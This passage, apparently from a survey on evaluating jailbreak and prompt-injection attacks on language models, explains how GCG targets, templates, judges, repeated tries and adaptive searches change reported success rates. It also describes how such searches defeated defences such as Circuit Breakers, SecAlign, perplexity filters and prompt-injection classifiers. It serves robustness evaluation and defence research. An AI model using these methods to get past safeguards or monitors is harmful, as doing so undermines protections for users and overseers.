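Longer suffixes lowered the loss for both targets. On the three newer models, they hardly changed the success rate with the usual target but raised it by 9 to 15 points with the chosen one. An evaluator who tested GCG with the usual target by lengthening the suffix would have seen the success rate level off and might have concluded that the search was thorough. On Llama-3, at least 69.7% of the requests had a working 40-token suffix, so a run with the usual target had a detection power of at most 24% (16.4/69.7).

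The judge that scored these attacks was also used to help choose the new targets, which could bias the scores in favour of those targets. But in a related test where GCG generated the entire prompt, the gains on Llama-3 were also large when measured with three other judges.

The usual target phrase may also be the one that developers have trained against most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on exactly such openings may be why the newer models tend to agree and then back out. If so, a low GCG success rate would partly measure how well a model resists one phrase, and their results suggest that this resistance does not extend to other openings.

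### Changing one ingredient at a time

Ben-Tov and Sharif separately tested eight published improvements to jailbreak searches on Gemma-3-12B. Their base version used the optimiser MAC, the token-forcing loss and agreeing targets written by Claude Opus 4.6. They optimised suffixes for 15 requests with three seeds each, and a trained classifier scored how well each suffix worked on 100 other requests. The table gives six of the eight changes, including the handwritten starting text from the earlier comparison on this model.

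| Change to the base search | Median score compared with the base |
|---|---|
| Replace the loss with one that pushes target tokens above all others by a margin | Slightly lower |
| Add a term that draws the model's attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Add a term that steers the model's internal state away from refusing | Slightly higher |
| Replace the target with the opening of an answer from a version of the model that does not refuse | More than 1.5 times as high |
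| Start from a handwritten instruction | More than twice as high, but more variable |
| Place the request and suffix in a handwritten template | Highest |

None of the first three changes, which altered the loss but kept the target, brought a consistent gain. Changing only the target, with the ordinary loss and optimiser, shifted the whole distribution of scores upwards. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that the usual target is itself a bottleneck. When they optimised each suffix on ten requests at once, targets from the non-refusing version reached about 2.9 times the base median.

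Search contributed little to the template's high score. With twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimised suffix, the template already scored 72%, compared with 2% for the same marks without it. Optimising a suffix for a single request added at most about 6 points. Someone who reported only the final score could easily have credited it to the search.

These scores come from one model and measure how well a suffix works on requests it was not optimised for. The effect on the suffix's own request could be smaller or larger. A target can be better because the model writes it more readily or because the model continues more harmfully afterwards, and the experiment does not separate the two. Both played a part in Zhu and colleagues' results, where outright refusals fell on Llama-3 and evasive answers fell on Gemma-2.

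### Optimising the judged answer

A better target is still a fixed string. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with an objective based on whole answers. At each step, their method works with up to four answers to the current prompt: the usual target, a random answer, the model's most likely answer, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. A judge gives each a score R between 0 and 1. The search then tries to increase

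Σᵢ [Rᵢ − average R of the other answers] × log p(yᵢ | x′),

which makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. With three answers scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. If the judge's score equals the probability that an answer is harmful, then maximising the average score over the model's possible answers maximises the chance of a harmful one. Ordinary GCG is the special case in which the only answer considered is the target, with a weight of 1.

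They tested the new objective on 200 harmful requests with GCG and their relaxation, PGD, and otherwise left the settings of each attack almost unchanged.

| Model | GCG, usual target | GCG, judged answers | PGD, usual target | PGD, judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
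| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

On Llama 3 8B, ordinary GCG's detection power was therefore at most 48% (35/73). The gap was wider for a version protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful answers. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the usual target and 23% with judged answers, so the usual search's detection power was at most 9%. When Geisler and colleagues started from harmful answers that the undefended model had given, the success rate reached 50%, but only on a subset of requests, so it is not comparable with the 2%.

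A method that optimises a judge's score can also exploit the judge's mistakes, and the GCG version used the same judge for the attack and the scoring. The PGD version used a different judge for the attack and still gained on every model, though by only 5 points on Llama 2. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen answers, but they note that the model with circuit breakers often produced stuttering text late in its answers.

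Much of the improvement came from choosing better among candidate prompts. An attack that picked token swaps at random and used judged answers only to select the best candidate still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin on Llama 3. This is consistent with RAL's strong results with random swaps in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark.

Other recent attacks also use complete answers. *TASO* (2025) alternates between optimising a suffix and revising the text around it based on the model's answers. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) samples targets from the model's own answers and scores them on qualities including harmfulness, relevance and whether they avoid refusing. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) guides its search with a judge that returns a probability. This could help with a problem Geisler and colleagues had, where their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and so gave the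 search little direction. They got round it partly by also scoring the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer.

These objectives are closer to the real goal but still only approximate it. Judging an answer can take hundreds of tokens, and estimating how often a prompt leads to harm takes many answers, so Geisler and colleagues cut answers to 128 tokens during the attack and used at most four at a time. The search over tokens is also as uncertain as before. If one of these attacks fails, that is stronger evidence of robustness than if ordinary GCG fails, but nobody knows how many jailbreaks these attacks miss.

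### Why rankings by loss and by success still agree

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, 14 optimisers ranked much the same by loss as by harmfulness, with a correlation of 0.90. This is compatible with the loss being a poor guide to harm, because every optimiser pursued the same target for a given request, so they differed mainly in P(target). Suppose a harmful answer follows the target 30% of the time and never follows another opening. Optimisers that produce the target in 90%, 60% and 20% of cases then succeed in 27%, 18% and 6%. The two rankings agree perfectly, although no optimiser can succeed more than 30% of the time. If the target led to harm 80% of the time, the same optimisers would succeed in 72%, 48% and 16% of cases, in the same order.

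Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how closely each model's answer matched the wording of the target. The ranking by this measure agreed even more closely with the ranking by loss, at 0.96, so a low loss does get the model to write something like the target.

The correlation is also between averages over 180 runs, for methods of very different strength. HotFlip's losses were much higher than PAL's, and a high loss usually means failure. The studies that found the loss uninformative mostly compared individual prompts at low losses, where averages across methods are little help in predicting which prompt will work.

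Zhu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the benchmark, because their failure rate barely changed as the loss fell. They used the fixed "Sure, here is" target, mostly older models, and a strict standard that counted incomplete and evasive answers as failures. If answers that begin with the target are almost never harmful, lowering the loss does little to raise the chance of a harmful answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif's targets were more varied, and may have led to harmful answers more often. Researchers therefore have to check how well loss predicts success for each model and target, for example by starting the model's answer with the target and counting how often the completed answer is harmful.

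## Why attack success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly

A low attack success rate can come from a robust model, a weak search or a poor target string, and papers usually differ in several of these at once. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2025) compares two searches on Llama-3.2-1B, using the same 300 harmful requests and the same judge. GCG succeeded on 1% of the requests. PRS, which swaps tokens at random and also puts the request in a handwritten template, succeeded on 95%. If the judge was right, GCG's detection power on this model was at most about 1%. A success rate therefore depends on the attack procedure as well as the model.

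Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. If researchers measured survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for the old one, a higher survival rate would not show that the new treatment is better. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. For a jailbreak, the quantity is the probability that an attack gets a truly harmful answer, under stated conditions and for a stated kind of request. Readers cannot tell most of this from a paper that reports only "ASR 40%".

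### Which way each choice pushes the result

The table lists seven choices that vary between papers and how each can distort the result.

| Choice | Makes the model look more robust | Makes the model look less robust |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per prompt | A small budget | A budget that no real attacker has |
| Tries per request | A single try | Thousands of tries, if real attackers get only a few |
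| Prompt length | A short suffix | Longer prompts than the product accepts |
| Fluency limit | A limit that the product does not enforce | No limit, although the product filters out odd text |
| Access | Prompts optimised on a different model | Gradients that real attackers cannot compute |
| Set of requests | Only requests that the model refuses most firmly | Requests that the model answers without any attack |
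| Judge | Misses harmful answers | Counts harmless answers as successes |

The relevant column depends on the claim. If the claim is that no adversarial prompt exists within the threat model, restricting the attack further can only make the model look more robust than it is. If the claim is about what attackers can do with their resources, the model can look either more or less robust than it is.

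Zou and colleagues, for example, had limited access to Claude when they measured a low success rate on it, since they had optimised the suffixes on other models.

The set of requests matters because some models comply with harmful requests without an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent fifty unaltered harmful requests to each model. According to its Qwen3 judge, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of them and Llama 2 to none. GCG's success rate was higher on Vicuna (34%) than on Llama 2 (18%), but the attack added only 10 points on Vicuna, compared with 18 on Llama 2. These gains are rough because they amount to only five and nine requests, but readers can't calculate them at all if a paper omits the rate for unaltered requests.

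### From one try to a thousand

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If an attack has a 0.1% chance of success per try, one paper could report a success rate of 0.1% and another 63% for the same attack on the same model, because the first allowed one try and the second counted any success in 1,000.

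If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound is the rate p at which 1,000 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. At that rate, another 1,000 tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The true rate may well be far lower. Even an evaluator who started out considering every value of p equally likely, which is pessimistic for a well-defended model, would give the next 1,000 tries about a 50% chance of producing a success.

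The bound also depends on how the tries were spread across requests. If ten tries on each of 100 requests all fail, those 1,000 failures imply an average success rate across the requests of at most about 0.3%. But for any one request, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the procedure that produced the tries, because a different attack or different settings would generate different prompts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) gave two procedures 500 tries per request on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating the plain request succeeded on about 7% of requests, and the paper's attack succeeded on 24%. Similarly, a thousand failed GCG suffixes optimised for the usual target give no bound on how often suffixes optimised for a better target would succeed, and more tries with the usual target wouldn't change that.

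Hughes and colleagues also measured how the attack's success rate grows with the number of tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of 159 requests when each was asked once in plain words. With the attack, the results were as follows.

| Maximum tries per request | Share of requests with a success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41% |
| about 6,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 78% |

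If every request had the same success rate per try, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply a per-try rate of about 0.5%, and 1,000 tries would break over 99% of the requests. The actual curve rose far more slowly, so some requests must have been much harder than others. The formula for repeated tries applies to one request at a time, and using the average rate in it overestimates the success rate after more tries.

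Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries. They fitted this relationship to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often. If a paper publishes the whole curve instead of a single success rate, readers can estimate the success rate for numbers of tries it did not test.

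As with repeated GCG runs, two models with the same single-try success rate can have very different success rates after many tries, depending on whether the same requests succeed each time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect within one model when they varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Over most of the range, the average single-try success rate hardly changed, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied.

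The number of tries each attack gets can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna, and DeepInception succeeded on 32%. But rewriting ran five searches with up to 25 answers in total, while DeepInception got one answer. When both could use at most five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. This limit also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

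### How much depends on the judge

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists the success criteria of seven jailbreak studies, and no two combine the same criterion with the same way of checking it. The GCG paper counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Another study uses a trained classifier to check whether the answer responds to the prompt, and a third has a language model rate how far the answer violates OpenAI's usage policy. An evasive answer that contains none of the listed phrases would be a success in the GCG paper but could be a failure in the third study.

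*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. It tested a family of translation-based attacks on three models with fifty requests each. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. The family ranked first among eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers then read the fifty answers from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected. In 31 of them, Vicuna had translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase but gives no help.

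The classifier did not always give higher success rates than the Qwen3 judge. For an attack based on persuasion, the classifier gave 6.7% and Qwen3 gave 52.7%. As with DeepInception, the study had no independent labels to show which judge was right.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, against Qwen2-7B-Instruct with different judge models that all followed the same instructions. The success rate was 6% with a Qwen model as judge, 10% with Mistral's Ministral and 88% with Google's Gemma. The judge also guided the search, so each figure comes from a separate run of the attack, and the 82-point range reflects differences in both the scoring and the prompts found. Success rates from other papers that use the same model to guide and score an attack also combine these two effects.

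Davis and colleagues propose a judge in which a language model reads only the answer and writes down the request it would satisfy. The judge then compares this reconstructed request with the original and with several decoys, which are similar requests for something different. It counts a success if the reconstruction matches the original in most comparisons. Measured this way, I-GCG's success rate was between 36% and 48%, depending on which of three models did the judging. The method almost never counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes. On answers that humans had labelled as fully meeting the request, its average error was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large, though better than the 0.62 of a judge that simply checks whether the answer complies. Davis and colleagues chose a judge that errs in this direction because they think false successes inflate published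 rates. But missed successes are the more dangerous error when testing a robustness claim, and Davis and colleagues warn against using their judge alone to certify that a model is safe.

If s is the true share of successful answers, m the share of successes that a judge misses and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then

reported rate = (1 − m) × s + f × (1 − s).

Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and measured how often several judges missed successful attacks and how often they counted failures as successes. Llama-3-70B with the instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, missed 42% of successes and counted 3% of failures as successes. The same model with the team's own instructions missed 6% and wrongly counted 10%. If half of a set of answers were truly harmful, the first judge would give a success rate of about 31% and the second 52%. A judge's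 error rates may also differ between attacks, because attacks can produce different kinds of answers, and a weaker attack can then get a higher score.

Judge errors add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, independently each time. With fifty tries per request, it would report a success on 39.5% of requests even if every answer were harmless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested this effect by sending Llama 2 each of its fifty requests, unaltered, 100 times. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Judge errors therefore probably explain part of the increase from 0% after one try to 50% after 100, but most of it appears to be real.

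False successes can also make a model look more robust. If a search stops at the first answer the judge marks as a success and a person later rejects that answer, the request counts as a failure even though the search had tries left. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand and found that this partly explained why the success curves for two models leveled off at large numbers of tries.

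### One fluency limit and one count of compute

Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks that generate very different kinds of text. GCG's suffixes look like nonsense, while other attacks produce ordinary sentences. A company can filter out strange text, so comparing success rates without limiting how strange the text can be favours attacks that don't restrict it.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and researchers usually compute it with a language model. The same text gets a different score from each model, so the same perplexity limit allows different texts on different models. Boreiko and colleagues used a simpler measure, based on how often each bigram, or pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in a collection of one trillion tokens. The probability of the second token after the first is the pair's count divided by the first token's count. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row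 is one divided by the geometric mean of the seven probabilities, so higher values mean rarer combinations.

They set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. A prompt is allowed if every run of eight tokens stays below it. They also gave every model the same system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, with safety rules taken from Llama 2. They measured the attacker's compute by counting the arithmetic operations needed to produce each prompt. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, so compute varied between attacks, unlike in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, where every optimiser had the same amount.

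Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models. The limit blocked nearly all prompts from the original versions of GCG and PRS. They then adapted each attack so that it searched only among prompts within the limit.

| Attack | How it produces the prompt | Average success, no limit | Average success, adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token swaps within a handwritten template | 89% | 82% |
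| GCG | Token swaps chosen with gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Variations on a prompt, with help from a language model | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix built from tokens the model finds probable | 10% | 10% |

Success rates on recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers reported. The earlier figures may still be correct, since those papers used different system prompts, judges and limits. Discrete searches succeeded more often than attacks led by language models, even though the latter are designed to write fluent text.

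PRS accounts for most of that lead. AutoDAN beat GCG on Gemma-2-2B (50% to 30%) and on Starling-7B (64% to 56%). Ben-Tov and Sharif's results suggest that much of PRS's success may come from its template rather than its search. AutoDAN and PAIR used Mixtral-8x7B as their helper model, which newer models have long surpassed, so attacks led by a stronger model might do better.

Even when papers share a threat model, their attack success rates depend on where the filter's limit is set. On Llama-2-7B, PRS succeeded on about 62% of fifty requests when the filter let through 99.9% of ordinary text. It struggled to exceed 25% when the filter let through only 95%, but a filter that strict would reject one ordinary text in twenty. The limit's strictness also varies by language. It rejected 0.3% of the benchmark's requests in English but 69% of them in Finnish.

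Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to a filter based on Llama-2-7B's own perplexity. The success rate was again 62%, but finding a successful prompt took about 4.5 times as much compute. With a fixed compute budget, that filter could therefore look like the stronger defence.

### What a shared benchmark fixes and leaves open

A shared benchmark can hold most of these choices constant. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems, published one in October 2026. It tests eight open models with the same 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The attacker sends a single message and has no access to the model's parameters. Each model receives every request both unaltered and transformed by known jailbreak techniques, and one automated judge grades all the answers by the same written standard.

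The paired design separates the effect of the attacks from the unsafe answers a model gives without them. Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe answers rose 7.57 points, from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The effect varied widely by category, with unsafe answers about violent crime rising from 1.56% to 16.67% and those involving sexual content falling from 20.31% to 17.67%. A paper could therefore report a much larger or smaller effect by choosing different requests.

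Maple and colleagues also explain why they could not always reproduce published success rates. The original papers defined success differently, tested older models or optimised prompts for a particular model. Their own results are not comparable across versions either. An earlier version reported a gap of 19.8 points, and they warn against reading the later drop as a safety improvement, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

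Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the transformed requests, or that the judge may have failed to decode the answers. Only the first explanation would mean that safety training had worked, and the data cannot distinguish between the three.

The judge also adds uncertainty. On 859 answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it flagged safe answers that often on the benchmark, it would report 37.9% of answers as unsafe even for a model that never gave an unsafe one, about twice the 18.65% it actually reported. It must therefore wrongly flag safe answers less often on the benchmark than on the labelled set, so readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. The benchmark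 grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error common to both but not errors that affect one model more than the other.

A low rate on this benchmark is also weak evidence that a model has no jailbreaks. The attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the model under test, and the benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, white-box attacks and, for now, closed models. It also averages success rates over attacks. Eleven attacks that each broke a different eleventh of the requests would have an average success rate of 9%, yet together they would break every request. Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does for its inputs, would avoid this problem.

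Maple and colleagues keep the exact attacks secret, partly so that developers cannot train their models against them. This makes a good score harder to fake, but only authorised reviewers can inspect the attacks, so outsiders cannot measure the attacks' detection power.

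## Defences that withstood weak searches and fell to stronger ones

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve recent defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used more computation for the search, which raised the success rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

### Twelve defences tested again

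Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection through untrusted text such as emails and web pages. They work in four ways:

- Three add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a gradient search has tuned to prevent harmful answers.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
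- Four use a separate classifier to block suspicious text: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the untrusted text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the system a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the model takes any of the same actions again.

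Nasr and colleagues write that researchers usually test such defences by reusing a fixed list of known attack prompts, by running a general search such as GCG with little computation, or both. Neither method is tailored to the defence being tested. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate of 2%, for example, came from the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model with tools such as email and calendars comes across planted instructions. Data Sentinel's designers did try GCG and some simple adaptive attacks, and reported that the defence detected almost all of them.

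Each of the new attacks repeats the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the system's responses, and using the most promising prompts to propose better ones. The researchers used GCG only against RPO, because they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable. In another attack, a language model proposed a prompt, saw the response and its score, and tried again up to five times. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to favour whatever had scored well. An evolutionary search had a language model rewrite earlier attempts, using at most 800 queries per case. Finally, more than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not just exploit flaws in the scoring.

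Against RPO, GCG succeeded on 96% of requests and reinforcement learning on 98%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The evolutionary search succeeded in 96% of AgentDojo cases against Meta-SecAlign. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The researchers tested the other seven defences on 80 AgentDojo cases, with several underlying models. These are the success rates of the benchmark's own fixed attack and of the evolutionary search on two of the models:

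| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
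| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested with it on that model would have appeared perfectly robust. On Gemini, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate against both PIGuard and MELON, though the search succeeded in most cases.

The search often succeeded without information about how the defence works, though having it helped. Against MELON on a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded in 76% of cases without that information and in 95% with MELON's paper and code.

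Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank the defences. They used different benchmarks for different defences and picked whichever attack they thought would work best. Within the table, a success rate near 70% measured on 80 cases has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Protect AI appears to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but the researchers excluded some cases for that defence only. Attacks on Gemini succeeded least often against PIGuard, but with PIGuard the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. The search may also have been weaker against GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers expect that running several searches per case would raise the success rate there.

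They also left out defences that fix the model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on these are bound to fail in most of the benchmark's cases. Such defences make the model somewhat less useful by limiting what it can do, but their exclusion means the twelve results do not imply that every defence fails.

### What people found that the search missed

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the evolutionary search for 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 20, so its detection power on them was 69%. If this search failed on a system, a 50% belief that the system is robust would rise to about 76%. That is much higher than a failed fixed attack could justify, but it still leaves about a one in four chance that the system is breakable.

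The contest had an advantage because up to several hundred people tried each case, while the search ran once. The researchers think restarts would help the search a lot, since its results vary widely between runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded on about 75% and the other two did worse than the search. This search was therefore roughly as good as one strong attacker, but it missed cases that a crowd could solve.

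Success rates per submission would have been misleading. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of contest submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, but PromptGuard probably did not make the model weaker. Participants differed in skill and effort, and the prizes rewarded them for shortening prompts that already worked, so these rates depended heavily on who kept submitting.

### When the search optimises against the wrong system

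A search can also fail because its setup differs slightly from the system under test. Chen and colleagues built a white-box attack, I²-GCG, to remove such differences. They tested it on three open models with four deterministic defences, which always treat the same input the same way. One was a perplexity filter, and the others added refusal examples, a safety reminder or a tuned safety prompt. Measured robustness was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the other. Their judge counted any answer without a recognisable refusal as a success, so some successes may have been harmless answers.

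They then removed one feature at a time from the 100-step attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind the perplexity filter.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate | Rate for each seed |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 88.0% | 90%, 88%, 86% |
| Ignores the filter while optimising | 8.0% | 2%, 0%, 22% |
| Ignores differences in tokenisation | 9.3% | 16%, 4%, 8% |
| Uses gradients to choose swaps | 42.7% | 42%, 82%, 4% |
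| Starts every request from the same suffix | 36.0% | 46%, 32%, 30% |

A tokenisation mismatch occurs when the finished text splits into different tokens from those the search optimised. An extra space between the request and the suffix can cause this, and the attack then fails for a reason unrelated to the defence.

The version that used gradients succeeded on 4% of requests with one seed and 82% with another, with the same model, filter and requests. A paper that used only one seed could have reported 96% robustness or 18%. Gradients probably hurt the search because the filter leaves them with little useful information. Chen and colleagues got better results by testing swaps without gradients, which fits how well random swaps did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark.

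With 500 steps, the full attack broke 99.3% of the requests, so nearly all of them were breakable, and each attack version's success rate in the table is close to its detection power. At a power of 9.3%, a failed attack raises a 50% belief in robustness to about 52%. Each filter, rewriting step or prompt template that a defence adds can make the deployed system differ from the one the attack was optimised against, so even a useless defence may lower the measured success rate.

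### Stopping the search but not the weakness

A carefully implemented search can still fail because a defence blocks the route it takes to adversarial prompts without removing them. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, found this with StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. Both train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data. GCG with its standard 500 steps succeeded in only 6% of cases against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B.

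Yang and colleagues then changed where the search started, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved while the defence is being trained. They searched for a suffix against an early checkpoint, which was still easy to attack, then used that suffix as the starting point for the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. This raised attack success rates to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign.

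Ordinary GCG improved only marginally when it got as many steps as the new method had used on each case, because its search was stuck. The new method's gain therefore did not come from more computation. On 20 cases with varied injected instructions, the new method succeeded in 80% and ordinary GCG, with equal steps, in 15%, so ordinary GCG's detection power was at most 19% (15/80).

Real attackers rarely have the checkpoints, but the final suffixes worked on the finished model, so that model was vulnerable. Yang and colleagues also showed that an attacker does not need the checkpoints if both the undefended and the defended model are public. They made 51 substitute checkpoints by blending the two models' parameters in different proportions, and the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases.

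Other defences rely on GCG's suffixes being unusual text, which a perplexity filter catches and a paraphraser removes. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* combined each of these with a Llama model trained never to write "purple". Against ordinary GCG suffixes, neither combination ever produced the word. The researchers then changed the attack in two simple ways, giving the prompt an ordinary average perplexity and getting the paraphraser to leave part of the text unchanged. The model then avoided the word in 0% of cases with the filter and 10.2% with the paraphraser.

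Continuous searches can also miss attacks that work. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) included a test of its defence against an attack that adjusts the model's input embeddings directly instead of choosing tokens. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to one model and 9.6% to the other. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) kept the attack but changed the optimiser and starting point, and generated several answers per attack. The success rate rose to 100% on both models, without any tuning of settings.

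An attacker can't send arbitrary embeddings to a hosted chatbot, so that result alone does not show that a text jailbreak exists. Reinforcement learning later found text jailbreaks. In experiments by Geisler and colleagues, GCG with the usual target had succeeded on only 2% of requests to a Circuit Breakers model. The studies used different requests and settings, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference in success rates.

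Some defences monitor a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. Attackers have defeated such defences by searching for prompts that produce both a harmful answer and normal-looking activity. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-evaluates one of these defences, argues that safety claims need adaptive testing to be credible.

### What a model learns from one weak search

Training a model on an attack's outputs can teach it to recognise those outputs without making it more robust in general. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* trained models to avoid the word "purple" and found that GCG still broke them. The paper then added ten of the successful suffixes at random to half the training prompts and trained the models further. It tested the retrained models on ten new suffixes that GCG had found against the models before this extra training. None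 of them worked, so the defence was perfect by this test.

When the researchers ran GCG again, directly on the retrained models, Vicuna avoided the word in 0% of cases and the Llama model in 8.7%. The new suffixes had tested whether the training carried over to similar attacks, but they came from the same search on the same older model, so they were too similar to the training examples to show what a new search would find. On a third model, Llama-2-chat, the repeated search worked only after they removed the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message.

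Adversarial training works better on image classifiers because Mądry's method generates new attacks against the current model at every training step. PGD makes this practical because it takes about 7 to 20 steps per image. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 prompts, and Jain and colleagues note that producing one attack string can take hours, even on several graphics processors. They trained on human-written jailbreaks instead, and the success rate of GCG's suffixes changed by less than one percentage point.

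But training on the suffixes made the search harder. GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps to break the original Llama model, at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after the first round of training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after the second. An evaluator with a fixed budget of 500 steps would have seen the success rate fall to zero.

### Why randomised defences still look strong

Chen and colleagues could not bring the measured robustness of randomised defences close to zero. These defences change the input at random before the model reads it, by replacing some tokens with random ones, by masking them, or by altering characters. With I²-GCG and a 20-token suffix, measured robustness was as follows:

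| Random change | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Mask tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Alter characters (SmoothLLM) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each and combines the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* explains that the defence exploits the fragility of GCG's suffixes, whose success rate often drops more than tenfold after small changes. The 2025 survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* reports that SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1%.

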